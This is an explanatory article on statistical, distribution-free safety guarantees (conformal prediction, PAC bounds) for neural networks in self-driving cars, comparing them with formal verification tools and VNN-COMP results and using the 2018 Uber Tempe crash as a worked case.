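# Distribution-free safety guarantees for deep learning in autonomous vehicles, and how far they can replace formal verification

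## What is being guaranteed when a self-driving car relies on deep learning?

A self-driving car depends on deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. The networks recognise pedestrians, forecast where other cars are heading and, in newer designs, choose the car's path. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone what a network will do with a new image, which worries safety engineers. Formal verification addresses this by proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. A distribution-free guarantee instead bounds an error probability or error rate, and the bound holds for finite data whatever the shape of the data distribution. Most such guarantees come from conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's outputs into sets or intervals that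 contain the truth with a chosen probability.

### One pedestrian, stage by stage

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

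On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's outputs moment by moment, giving an unusually detailed record of how such a chain processed one pedestrian.

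In one crash, the car's radar detected a woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but was never "pedestrian". In today's cars, objects are usually labelled by a learned component, a part of the driving system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Such a component can also miss a person altogether, or place the person a metre to one side of their true position.

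The wrong labels led the software to mispredict the woman's path. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and, without that record, predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. No forecast put her even partly in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. Neural networks now commonly do this forecasting too, and if one wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, the planner has no reason to slow the car.

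The system planned a path around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, a new forecast put her fully in the lane, and that path no longer worked. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, and a rule meant to guard against false alarms held back the brakes for one second. The system then planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph. In a control fault, by contrast, the plan would be sound but the brake command would arrive late or be too weak. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists neural networks for every stage of the chain, including low-level control.

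The NTSB said the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

Many newer designs merge the stages into an end-to-end system, in which developers train everything from sensor input to driving output towards one final goal. Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Many other end-to-end systems keep recognisable intermediate products, such as objects or maps of occupied space, as Guan, Liu and colleagues note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo runs the robotaxi service with the longest driverless record, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained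 end to end but still outputs objects and road elements, with a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar, though Axios noted that this argument also suits a company with Waymo's head start.

When a car's software draws a box around a pedestrian, engineers can compare the box with the pedestrian's true position and count the errors. If the car instead uses a single network with no intermediate outputs, they have no true values to compare with the numbers inside the network, so a guarantee has to apply to the trajectory or the drive as a whole.

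### Three statements about one detector

A pedestrian detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian in a camera image. Its developers might report that, in a test on 5,000 labelled pedestrians, the predicted box enclosed the whole person in 4,600 cases, or 92%. That score describes only those 5,000 pedestrians. Anyone who uses it to predict how the detector will perform on tomorrow's drive assumes, usually without saying so, that the drive will resemble the test set.

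A proof about the same detector would show that, for every image that differs from a particular photograph by no more than a stated amount, the detector outputs at least one box labeled "pedestrian" with a confidence above a stated threshold. This guarantee has no exceptions and needs no assumption about how often anything happens, but it covers only images close to that photograph. A different pedestrian in a different photograph needs a new proof. Broader proofs are difficult because the networks are large and "pedestrian" is hard to define mathematically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between proof tools, includes a benchmark of this form, proposed by the team behind the proof tool α,β-CROWN. Its network is a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has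 a much smaller core than the original to make verification simpler.

The statistical bound takes a third form. Add a margin of C pixels to every side of each predicted box. Then the widened box will contain the whole of the next detected pedestrian with probability at least 90%. To write this as a formula, let R be the nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a prediction missed the truth on one example. Here R is the largest distance, in pixels, by which the pedestrian sticks out of the predicted box. With δ for the permitted failure probability, in this case 0.1, the guarantee is

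P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The developers obtain C by ranking the detector's errors on labelled examples. They don't need to know how the network works internally. A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with a larger margin.

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) shows how much the margin can matter. The raw predicted boxes fully covered only 10.6% of the signals that the detector had found. A fixed margin raised this figure to 92.1%, and a margin proportional to box size raised it to 89.4%, against a target of 90%. The 89.4% result does not contradict the theory, because the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all situations and calibration sets, and a single run can fall above or below the target. Because the guarantee averages over situations, a detector that fails only at night could satisfy a 90% bound if night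 scenes are rare enough.

A larger gap in this bound is that it covers only objects the detector has found, not those it has missed, as Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. For a car, missing a pedestrian is the worse case. Bounding the share of missed objects calls for a related technique, risk control, which uses data to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit.

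### The shuffled deck

The labelled examples used for the margin are called the calibration set. Developers keep them out of training and use them to set the threshold that the guarantee depends on. Training examples are unsuitable because a network usually performs better on data it has already fitted. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 500 fresh examples as a moderate size.

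Errors on past drives can bound the error on a new one if the drives are equally likely to have come in any order. Suppose a detector's worst error is recorded on each of 999 calibration drives and then on the next drive. The next drive's error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is among the 100 largest is one in ten. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution.

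The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the examples does not change when their order is shuffled. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but independence is not required. Cards dealt without replacement are also exchangeable, since every order is equally likely even though each card changes what remains in the deck. Driving data raise the further question of what should count as one sample. Timans and colleagues treat each object as a separate sample, even where several come from the same image. A hundred successive video frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one sample than to a hundred.

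The conditions a system meets in use may also differ from those in which its calibration data were recorded, a problem called distribution shift. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a team that collects its calibration images in the morning and runs its system in the afternoon, when the light has changed and more people are out eating lunch.

Developers limit such surprises by fixing an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. A domain specifies which conditions may occur but not how often, and a statistical bound depends on both. If a fleet is calibrated mostly on daytime drives and then expands its night service, it stays within its domain, but its drives no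 longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

The list also doesn't guarantee that the car can handle everything on it. The Tempe crash happened inside the domain, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times, but the system wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which Waymo vehicles were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into work sites. Roadworks come and go on streets that otherwise stay the same, so last year's recordings may contain few examples of closures like this month's.

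Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework for conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, and in 2002 Vovk and collaborators added the version with a separate calibration set. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. Robotics and driving researchers began using the method seriously only in the early 2020s. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by de Grancey and colleagues on locating pedestrians as an early example. Work on tracking, trajectory planning and whole control systems followed within a couple of years.

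### From the component to the vehicle

The guarantees described so far apply to a single component. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the whole vehicle is safe, and a guarantee for one component does not establish that.

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, so a guarantee that objects of her size are detected in time would have held. The system failed afterwards, in how it handled labels and in its braking rules. A car can also be safe when a component errs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) would let a monitor ignore a misclassified object when the mistake has no effect on the control decision. A backup system can also prevent a crash. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking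 would have performed if Uber's system had not switched it off. Assuming ideal sensors, the simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

Another obstacle is that a guarantee for single video frames weakens over many frames. Suppose the widened box contains the pedestrian in any one frame with probability 99%. A ten-second encounter at ten frames a second has 100 frames. If nobody knows how the errors in different frames depend on one another, the only safe way to bound the chance of an error during the encounter is to add up the 1% allowed for each frame. The total is 100%, so there is no guarantee for the encounter as a whole. Although this method is useless over a drive, it works well on a small scale. Ries and colleagues, for example, give each of a box's four coordinates a quarter of the permitted error to obtain a bound for the complete box.

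Components can also fail together. Low sun may blind the pedestrian detector and wash out a traffic light at the same time, and the two components' separate error rates do not measure how often this happens. Bensalem and colleagues accept an overall error rate for a perception component only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they ask for a guarantee that applies to the particular input.

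A car's braking and steering change what its cameras record next, but a calibration set comes from drives already completed by someone else or by an older version of the software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares testing on replayed recordings to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but does not react. A planner that keeps closer to parked cars than the earlier drivers did will show the detector views that are rare in the calibration set. Even without this feedback, good component scores are a weak guide to good driving, because perception modules are often trained to optimize detection measures that Guan and colleagues call "only weakly related to planning".

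One way around these difficulties is to treat each whole drive as a single sample and score it by something that matters to people, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian. The bound then applies to the vehicle directly. This requires far more data, because a drive that yields thousands of labelled boxes yields only one such score, and a change to any part of the software may require a new set of drives. Bensalem and colleagues prefer to derive a statistical guarantee for the system from guarantees for its components, though they leave a key step of the derivation to future work. They also acknowledge that such a guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, which would rule out failure altogether, but they consider a deterministic guarantee impractical because of the uncertainty of the open road.

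## Why can these networks not simply be proved safe?

Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee impractical for a whole vehicle on an open road. Guarantees are more practical for single networks. Software tools already prove statements about neural networks automatically, and an annual competition has tracked their progress since 2020. What the tools can prove depends on how much computation a proof requires and whether anyone can write down what the network is supposed to do.

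### The problem in symbols

A network computes a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and its output f(x) is another list, such as a score for each kind of object. To verify the network, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, and a tool tries to prove that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verification tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the property. If the tool finds one, the property is false and the engineer can study that input. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before establishing either result.

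The most studied property is local robustness, which the earlier proof established for small changes to one photograph. For a correctly classified image x₀, the set X contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no single number in the image changes by more than ε, and ψ requires the class to stay the same.

Testing cannot settle such a property. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are already more than 10^1465 possible images.

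### Pushing an interval through two neurons

Verification tools use a method called bound propagation, which passes the whole set X through the network at once instead of testing images one by one. It works layer by layer and tracks the range that each number can take.

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network, adapted from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, with two inputs x₁ and x₂ that can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output z:

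y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

Suppose safety requires z to stay below 2.5. The simplest method uses plain intervals. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after ReLU each lies between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the proof fails.

In fact z never exceeds 2. y₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and y₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. The intervals miss this because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same x₂. This loss compounds in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some handwritten-digit recognition networks, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

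A method called CROWN loses less because it writes each bound as a formula in the original inputs. For y between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) never rises above the straight line y/2 + 1. Applying that line to both neurons gives

z ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still too high. Both bounds are sound, meaning that the true maximum never lies above them. But a sound bound can be too loose to show whether the network is safe, and then the tool can only report "unknown".

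Branch and bound removes the uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, a tool can cut up the input set or fix the sign of an unstable neuron, one whose weighted sum can be positive or negative within X. In the example, split on y₁:

- If y₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and z ≤ y₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If y₁ is zero or more, the first neuron outputs y₁ exactly, and z ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound still equals 3, so the tool has to split again, on y₂.
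- If y₂ is also zero or more, z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If y₂ is negative, z = y₁ ≤ 2.

Every case now stays below 2.5, which completes the proof.

Two unstable neurons needed three cases here and could have needed four. Fifty could need 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which tools limit by tightening the bounds after each split and discarding whatever cases they can. The paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, so a general way to avoid this growth is unlikely.

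### What the tools can settle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. Participants voted 16 of the benchmarks into a regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark were meant to total no more than six hours. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, scored nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

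The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It settled 2,575 of about 2,700 instances in the regular track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. That total somewhat overstates the state of the art, because 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

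Results are more mixed on the benchmarks closest to driving. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on these and, for comparison, on two general image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Input numbers that may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Classifies photographs | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | Classify 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
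| Traffic signs | Classify road signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| YOLO | Detects objects | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB | Detects road signs | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| cGAN | Draws a car ahead and estimates its distance | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled all 18 instances for VGG16, by far the largest network here with 138 million parameters, but left 75 of 200 unsettled for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

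The size of the input region matters more. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel vary, while others let every pixel vary. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons may keep the same sign throughout the region and never need splitting. In the transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 input values may change by 1/255, or one brightness step. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that robustness tools were limited either in the number of neurons they could handle or in the number of inputs that could vary. The VGG16 result does not contradict this.

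Some types of layer are also harder to verify than others. VGG16 consists of convolutions, ReLUs and a step that picks the largest of several values, all of which are made of straight-line pieces. Transformers multiply computed quantities by one another and apply exponentials, operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. To make verification feasible, the benchmark uses transformers cut down to two or three layers, with one kind of normalisation replaced by a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

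The benchmark's designers had removed every image for which a quick attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof, so the 125 successes and 75 open cases out of 200 all come from hard images. Each case had a limit of 100 seconds.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its designers rewrite an existing network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more neurons whose sign is in doubt. α,β-CROWN left 49 of the benchmark's 220 instances unsettled.

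The traffic-sign result differs because the tool gave an answer in almost every case, and the answer was nearly always that the network failed. The networks are compact, with weights mostly limited to +1 and −1, and the best of them reads 96% of German signs correctly. The designers chose three images for each of three networks and tried five sizes of disturbance, which gave 45 instances. The tool found counterexamples in 43 of them, so at least seven of the nine instances with the smallest disturbance must have failed. A high test score is evidently poor evidence of how a network handles slightly altered versions of the test images.

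For the cut-down YOLO object detector, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 properties. The tool NNV reported 71, but one of its modes relies on conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Mistakes in the provers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, SoundnessBench, contains 50 instances, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is probably the result of a bug. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs on it, and the tool CORA reported 18. The organisers' long-term aim is to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check.

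Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while a car's processor rounds after every operation. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter check that runs every counterexample in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

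### More computing power

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Writing a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming. The problems have grown more slowly. The VGG16, transformer, traffic-sign and YOLO benchmarks returned with the same number of instances as the year before. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) speeds up branch and bound with tighter bounds and a better choice of splits, and tests the method on handwritten digits and 32 by 32 images.

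Memory is one bottleneck that extra hardware can relieve. The usual tools need a network's weights and the matrices that describe its bounds to fit on one GPU. The weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the load over two GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the bound matrices. Peak memory on each GPU fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The bounds were looser, because the method falls back on plain intervals inside the divided parts of the network, and this caused the error of 792. The second method stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only while a layer needs it. The bounds then match those from a single GPU bit for bit, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39% on wide networks. This method produced a complete proof for one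 property of an image classifier from the competition with 19 convolutional layers.

Once branch and bound was running, however, most of the memory was used for numbers that the tool stores for each neuron to tighten its bounds, and neither method was designed to divide those. Adding GPUs also increases the speed of checking cases only in proportion to the number of GPUs, whereas each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

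### Writing down "contains a pedestrian"

Even if a tool could prove or disprove any property of any network in a second, an engineer would still have to specify the property. For a pedestrian detector, the natural property is that the network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. To check this, the tool would need a formula over pixel values that defines the set X of such images, and nobody knows how to write that formula.

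In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) argues that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that if people could do it, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Engineers use learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, so they also have no specification to verify the network against. Ordinary software is easier to specify, since requirements such as "the program terminates" have a natural mathematical form.

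Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a human judgement. A person has labelled one photograph "pedestrian", and it seems safe to assume that a barely altered copy still shows a pedestrian. The formula then only has to define which images are close to that photograph.

That limits the region severely. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands against a pale wall and moves sideways by a single pixel, the pixel values along the edge of the coat change by far more than one brightness step, and the proof does not cover the new image. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, does model the movement of a camera looking at indoor objects. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 44 mph, as Uber's was in Tempe, covers that distance in about half a microsecond.

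A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but not that the answer is correct. If a detector misses a pedestrian at night, a tool may well be able to prove that it would also miss the pedestrian in any slightly altered version of the image.

### The case for proving what can be stated

Researchers in formal verification can argue that many useful properties are easy to write down when the inputs are physical quantities. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A requirement can refer to these inputs directly and cover a large range of encounters. When researchers first posed ten properties for these networks, some checks took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools settled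 all 186 instances, taking less than two minutes on each.

Control problems allow even broader claims. The competition's Cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety condition holds for every state within fixed limits, for systems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. In 2026 the organisers added a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, the function that keeps a set distance from the car in front. Such proofs suit the later stages of a driving system, where distances and speeds are explicit numbers. But they assume those numbers are correct, and in a self-driving car the perception network produces them.

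For networks that steer directly from camera images, some researchers replace the pixels with a much shorter description. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded images and steering commands while an autopilot drove a car round a track in the CARLA simulator. They reduced each image to 80 by 64 grey pixels and trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress the image into eight numbers and rebuild it from them. Images that call for similar steering tend to lie close together in this eight-dimensional space.

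The researchers then drew a region in that space around the images with a given label, such as a right turn. They connected the autoencoder's decoder D, which rebuilds images, to the steering network F, and used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that F(D(z)) is a right turn for every point z in the region. This represented "images that call for a right turn" as a set that a tool can handle, with far more variety than small changes to a single photograph would give.

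The tool proved five properties on each of two steering networks, taking under a second for each of the ten combinations. Two properties required the car to steer to the correct side of the road, and three required the steering value to stay within a given range. Checking the first two directly on pixels, with changes in brightness, took roughly seven to eleven times as long.

Parameshwaran and Wang also retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added blur and repeated the checks. Of 50 combinations of network, property and disturbance, 45 passed. In one of the five failures, the larger network no longer had a guarantee of steering right when it should if brightness varied between 50% and 150% of normal. Developers can use such results to compare two designs or decide what data to collect next.

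The meaning of the proofs depends on the decoder. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that rebuilding an image hardly changes the steering network's output, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. They measure this difference on recorded images, and the proof does not cover it. The guarantee also excludes any scene the decoder cannot produce. A pedestrian on the track would be one, because the researchers processed their images to keep little besides lane markings.

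The source of the labels is also somewhat unclear. The paper describes them as the autopilot's recorded steering, but its formal definition of a region selects images by the steering network's own output. Under that definition, a proof shows only that the network behaves consistently between images on which it already gave the desired answer, not that the answer was correct.

The cGAN benchmark in the table works similarly. Its image generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings, and the property to verify is that a second network estimates roughly the same distance from the generated image. All 21 instances have definite answers, and in 12 of them the estimate can be wrong.

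A robustness proof covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including any that an attacker designs, which no amount of testing can do. A counterexample is a specific image that developers can examine and train on. Neither shows how much future driving will fall inside the checked regions.

Bensalem and colleagues consider an error rate relatively easy to specify for object detection. People can mark the pedestrians in a set of images and count how many the detector misses, without defining what a pedestrian is. Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real task, because failures are so easy to find. If they are right, the claim that a detector finds every pedestrian is false, and a faster verifier would only find a counterexample sooner.

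## How does a distribution-free guarantee work, and what does it promise?

A distribution-free guarantee uses the number of pedestrians a system missed on past drives to bound the chance that it will miss one on the next drive. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a system that has never failed in testing.

### Test drives without a failure

Suppose a car completes n independent test drives without a failure. Each drive has the same unknown probability p of failure. The engineers want evidence that p is below a limit α, say 5%.

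If p were α or more, the chance of n clean drives in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. The engineers choose n large enough to push this chance down to a small number δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 clean drives are enough. Cutting δ to 0.5% for greater certainty raises the number only to 104. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate takes many more drives. Cutting α to 0.5% with δ still at 5% raises the number to 598, and the rates that matter for fatal crashes are far smaller still.

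The limit α concerns the next drive, while δ concerns the luck of the test. A car that fails on 5% of its drives or more would still pass a test of 59 drives up to 5% of the time. This does not mean that a car that has passed is unsafe with probability 5%, which would also depend on how many unsafe cars enter the test. Statisticians call a guarantee of this kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to α and "probably" to δ. (The formula for the widened boxes used δ for the permitted failure probability. From here on that quantity is α, which is the more common notation.)

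A few failures do not ruin the test. If k of the n drives fail, the engineers can still claim a failure rate below α when a car at that rate would rarely have done so well:

Σ (n choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the binomial probability of k or fewer failures, and for k = 0 it reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. A single failure raises the required number of drives from 59 to 93. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) applied this sum to a simulation of three cars avoiding one another. They simulated 3,684,118 starting positions from a set that a neural network had marked as safe. Of these, 731 were unsafe, and they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set was safe.

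### Letting the data set the threshold

The binomial bound requires engineers to define failure before the test begins. Those building a distance estimator may not know how large an error to count as a failure. They would rather choose the failure rate and learn from the data what error size corresponds to it. Split conformal prediction allows this. It is called "split" because it divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set.

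Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its developers have 199 labelled drives that they did not use for training. They pick one estimate at random from each drive, so that the drive is the independent unit, meaning that each drive counts as one separate draw in the statistics. They accept an error probability α of 5% and proceed as follows.

1. They choose a nonconformity score. Here it is the distance error R, the absolute difference between the true and the estimated distance.
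2. They compute this score for each of the n = 199 calibration examples.
3. They compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190.
4. They sort the errors and take the 190th smallest as the threshold C. Suppose it is 1.8 metres.
5. They attach an interval of 1.8 metres either way to every new estimate.

If the network estimates 40 metres, the planner uses a range from 38.2 to 41.8 metres. Such a range contains the true distance with probability at least 95%.

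The proof is a stricter version of the argument about drives in a shuffled order. R₂₀₀ is the error on the new drive, and we assume for now that no two errors are equal. If all 200 drives are exchangeable, R₂₀₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200.

Suppose its rank is 190 or lower. Then at most 189 calibration errors are smaller, so the 190th smallest calibration error lies above it and the threshold covers it. Suppose instead that its rank is 191 or higher. Then at least 190 calibration errors are smaller, so the threshold lies below it and the interval misses the true distance. The interval therefore succeeds exactly when the rank is 190 or lower, which has probability

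k/(n + 1) = 190/200 = 95%.

For other values of n and α, rounding up ensures that k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α. Ties among the errors can only raise the probability of success.

A system could also reach 95% coverage by using very wide intervals, but this method doesn't exceed 95% by much. Angelopoulos and Bates note that when the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 95.5% here.

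With too little data, the method gives no usable answer. For 18 calibration errors, the rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 values to rank. The new error has a 1/19 (5.3%) chance of being the largest of the 19, which exceeds the allowed 5%, and the data place no limit on how large it could then be, so the threshold has to be infinite. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum for a finite threshold as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the allowed error probability. This requires 19 examples for an error probability of 5% and 99 for 1%.

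The guarantee holds whichever score is used, but the choice largely determines whether the result is useful. An interval of 1.8 metres either way is probably too wide for a car 10 metres ahead and too narrow for one 150 metres ahead in rain. Developers can train a second network to predict the size of the error and divide each error by that prediction. The threshold then becomes a multiplier on the predicted error, so the interval widens where that prediction is large. Alternatively, they can train the network to output a low and a high estimate, and use how far the true value falls outside that range as the score. If the second network or the low and high estimates are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the intervals will be wide where they don't need to be.

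When the output is a label, the method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. The score is one minus the network's confidence in the true label, and the set includes every label with enough confidence. The set for a clear image may contain only "pedestrian", while the set for a blurred one may contain both "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

### An unlucky calibration set

The 95% probability is taken over the random selection of both the calibration drives and the new drive. Lindemann and colleagues tested such a guarantee by simulating a robot with noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and one new test case. Against a target of 95%, coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The random error with 500 repetitions is about one percentage point.

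A carmaker calibrates once, installs the threshold in a fleet and keeps it for months, rather than drawing a new calibration set for every drive. If the 199 calibration drives happened to be easy, the threshold is too small and every car in the fleet has the same fault.

This risk can be calculated exactly if the drives are independent and the error distribution is continuous. An error's percentile is the share of all possible errors that are no larger. The percentiles of the 199 calibration errors are random numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold's true coverage is its own percentile, which is the 190th smallest of those numbers. By a standard result that *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses in its proofs, the kth smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

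In the example, this distribution is Beta(190, 10). Its mean is 95%, which matches the marginal guarantee, and its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. The true coverage falls below 95% for 46% of calibration sets and below about 92.2% for one set in twenty. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

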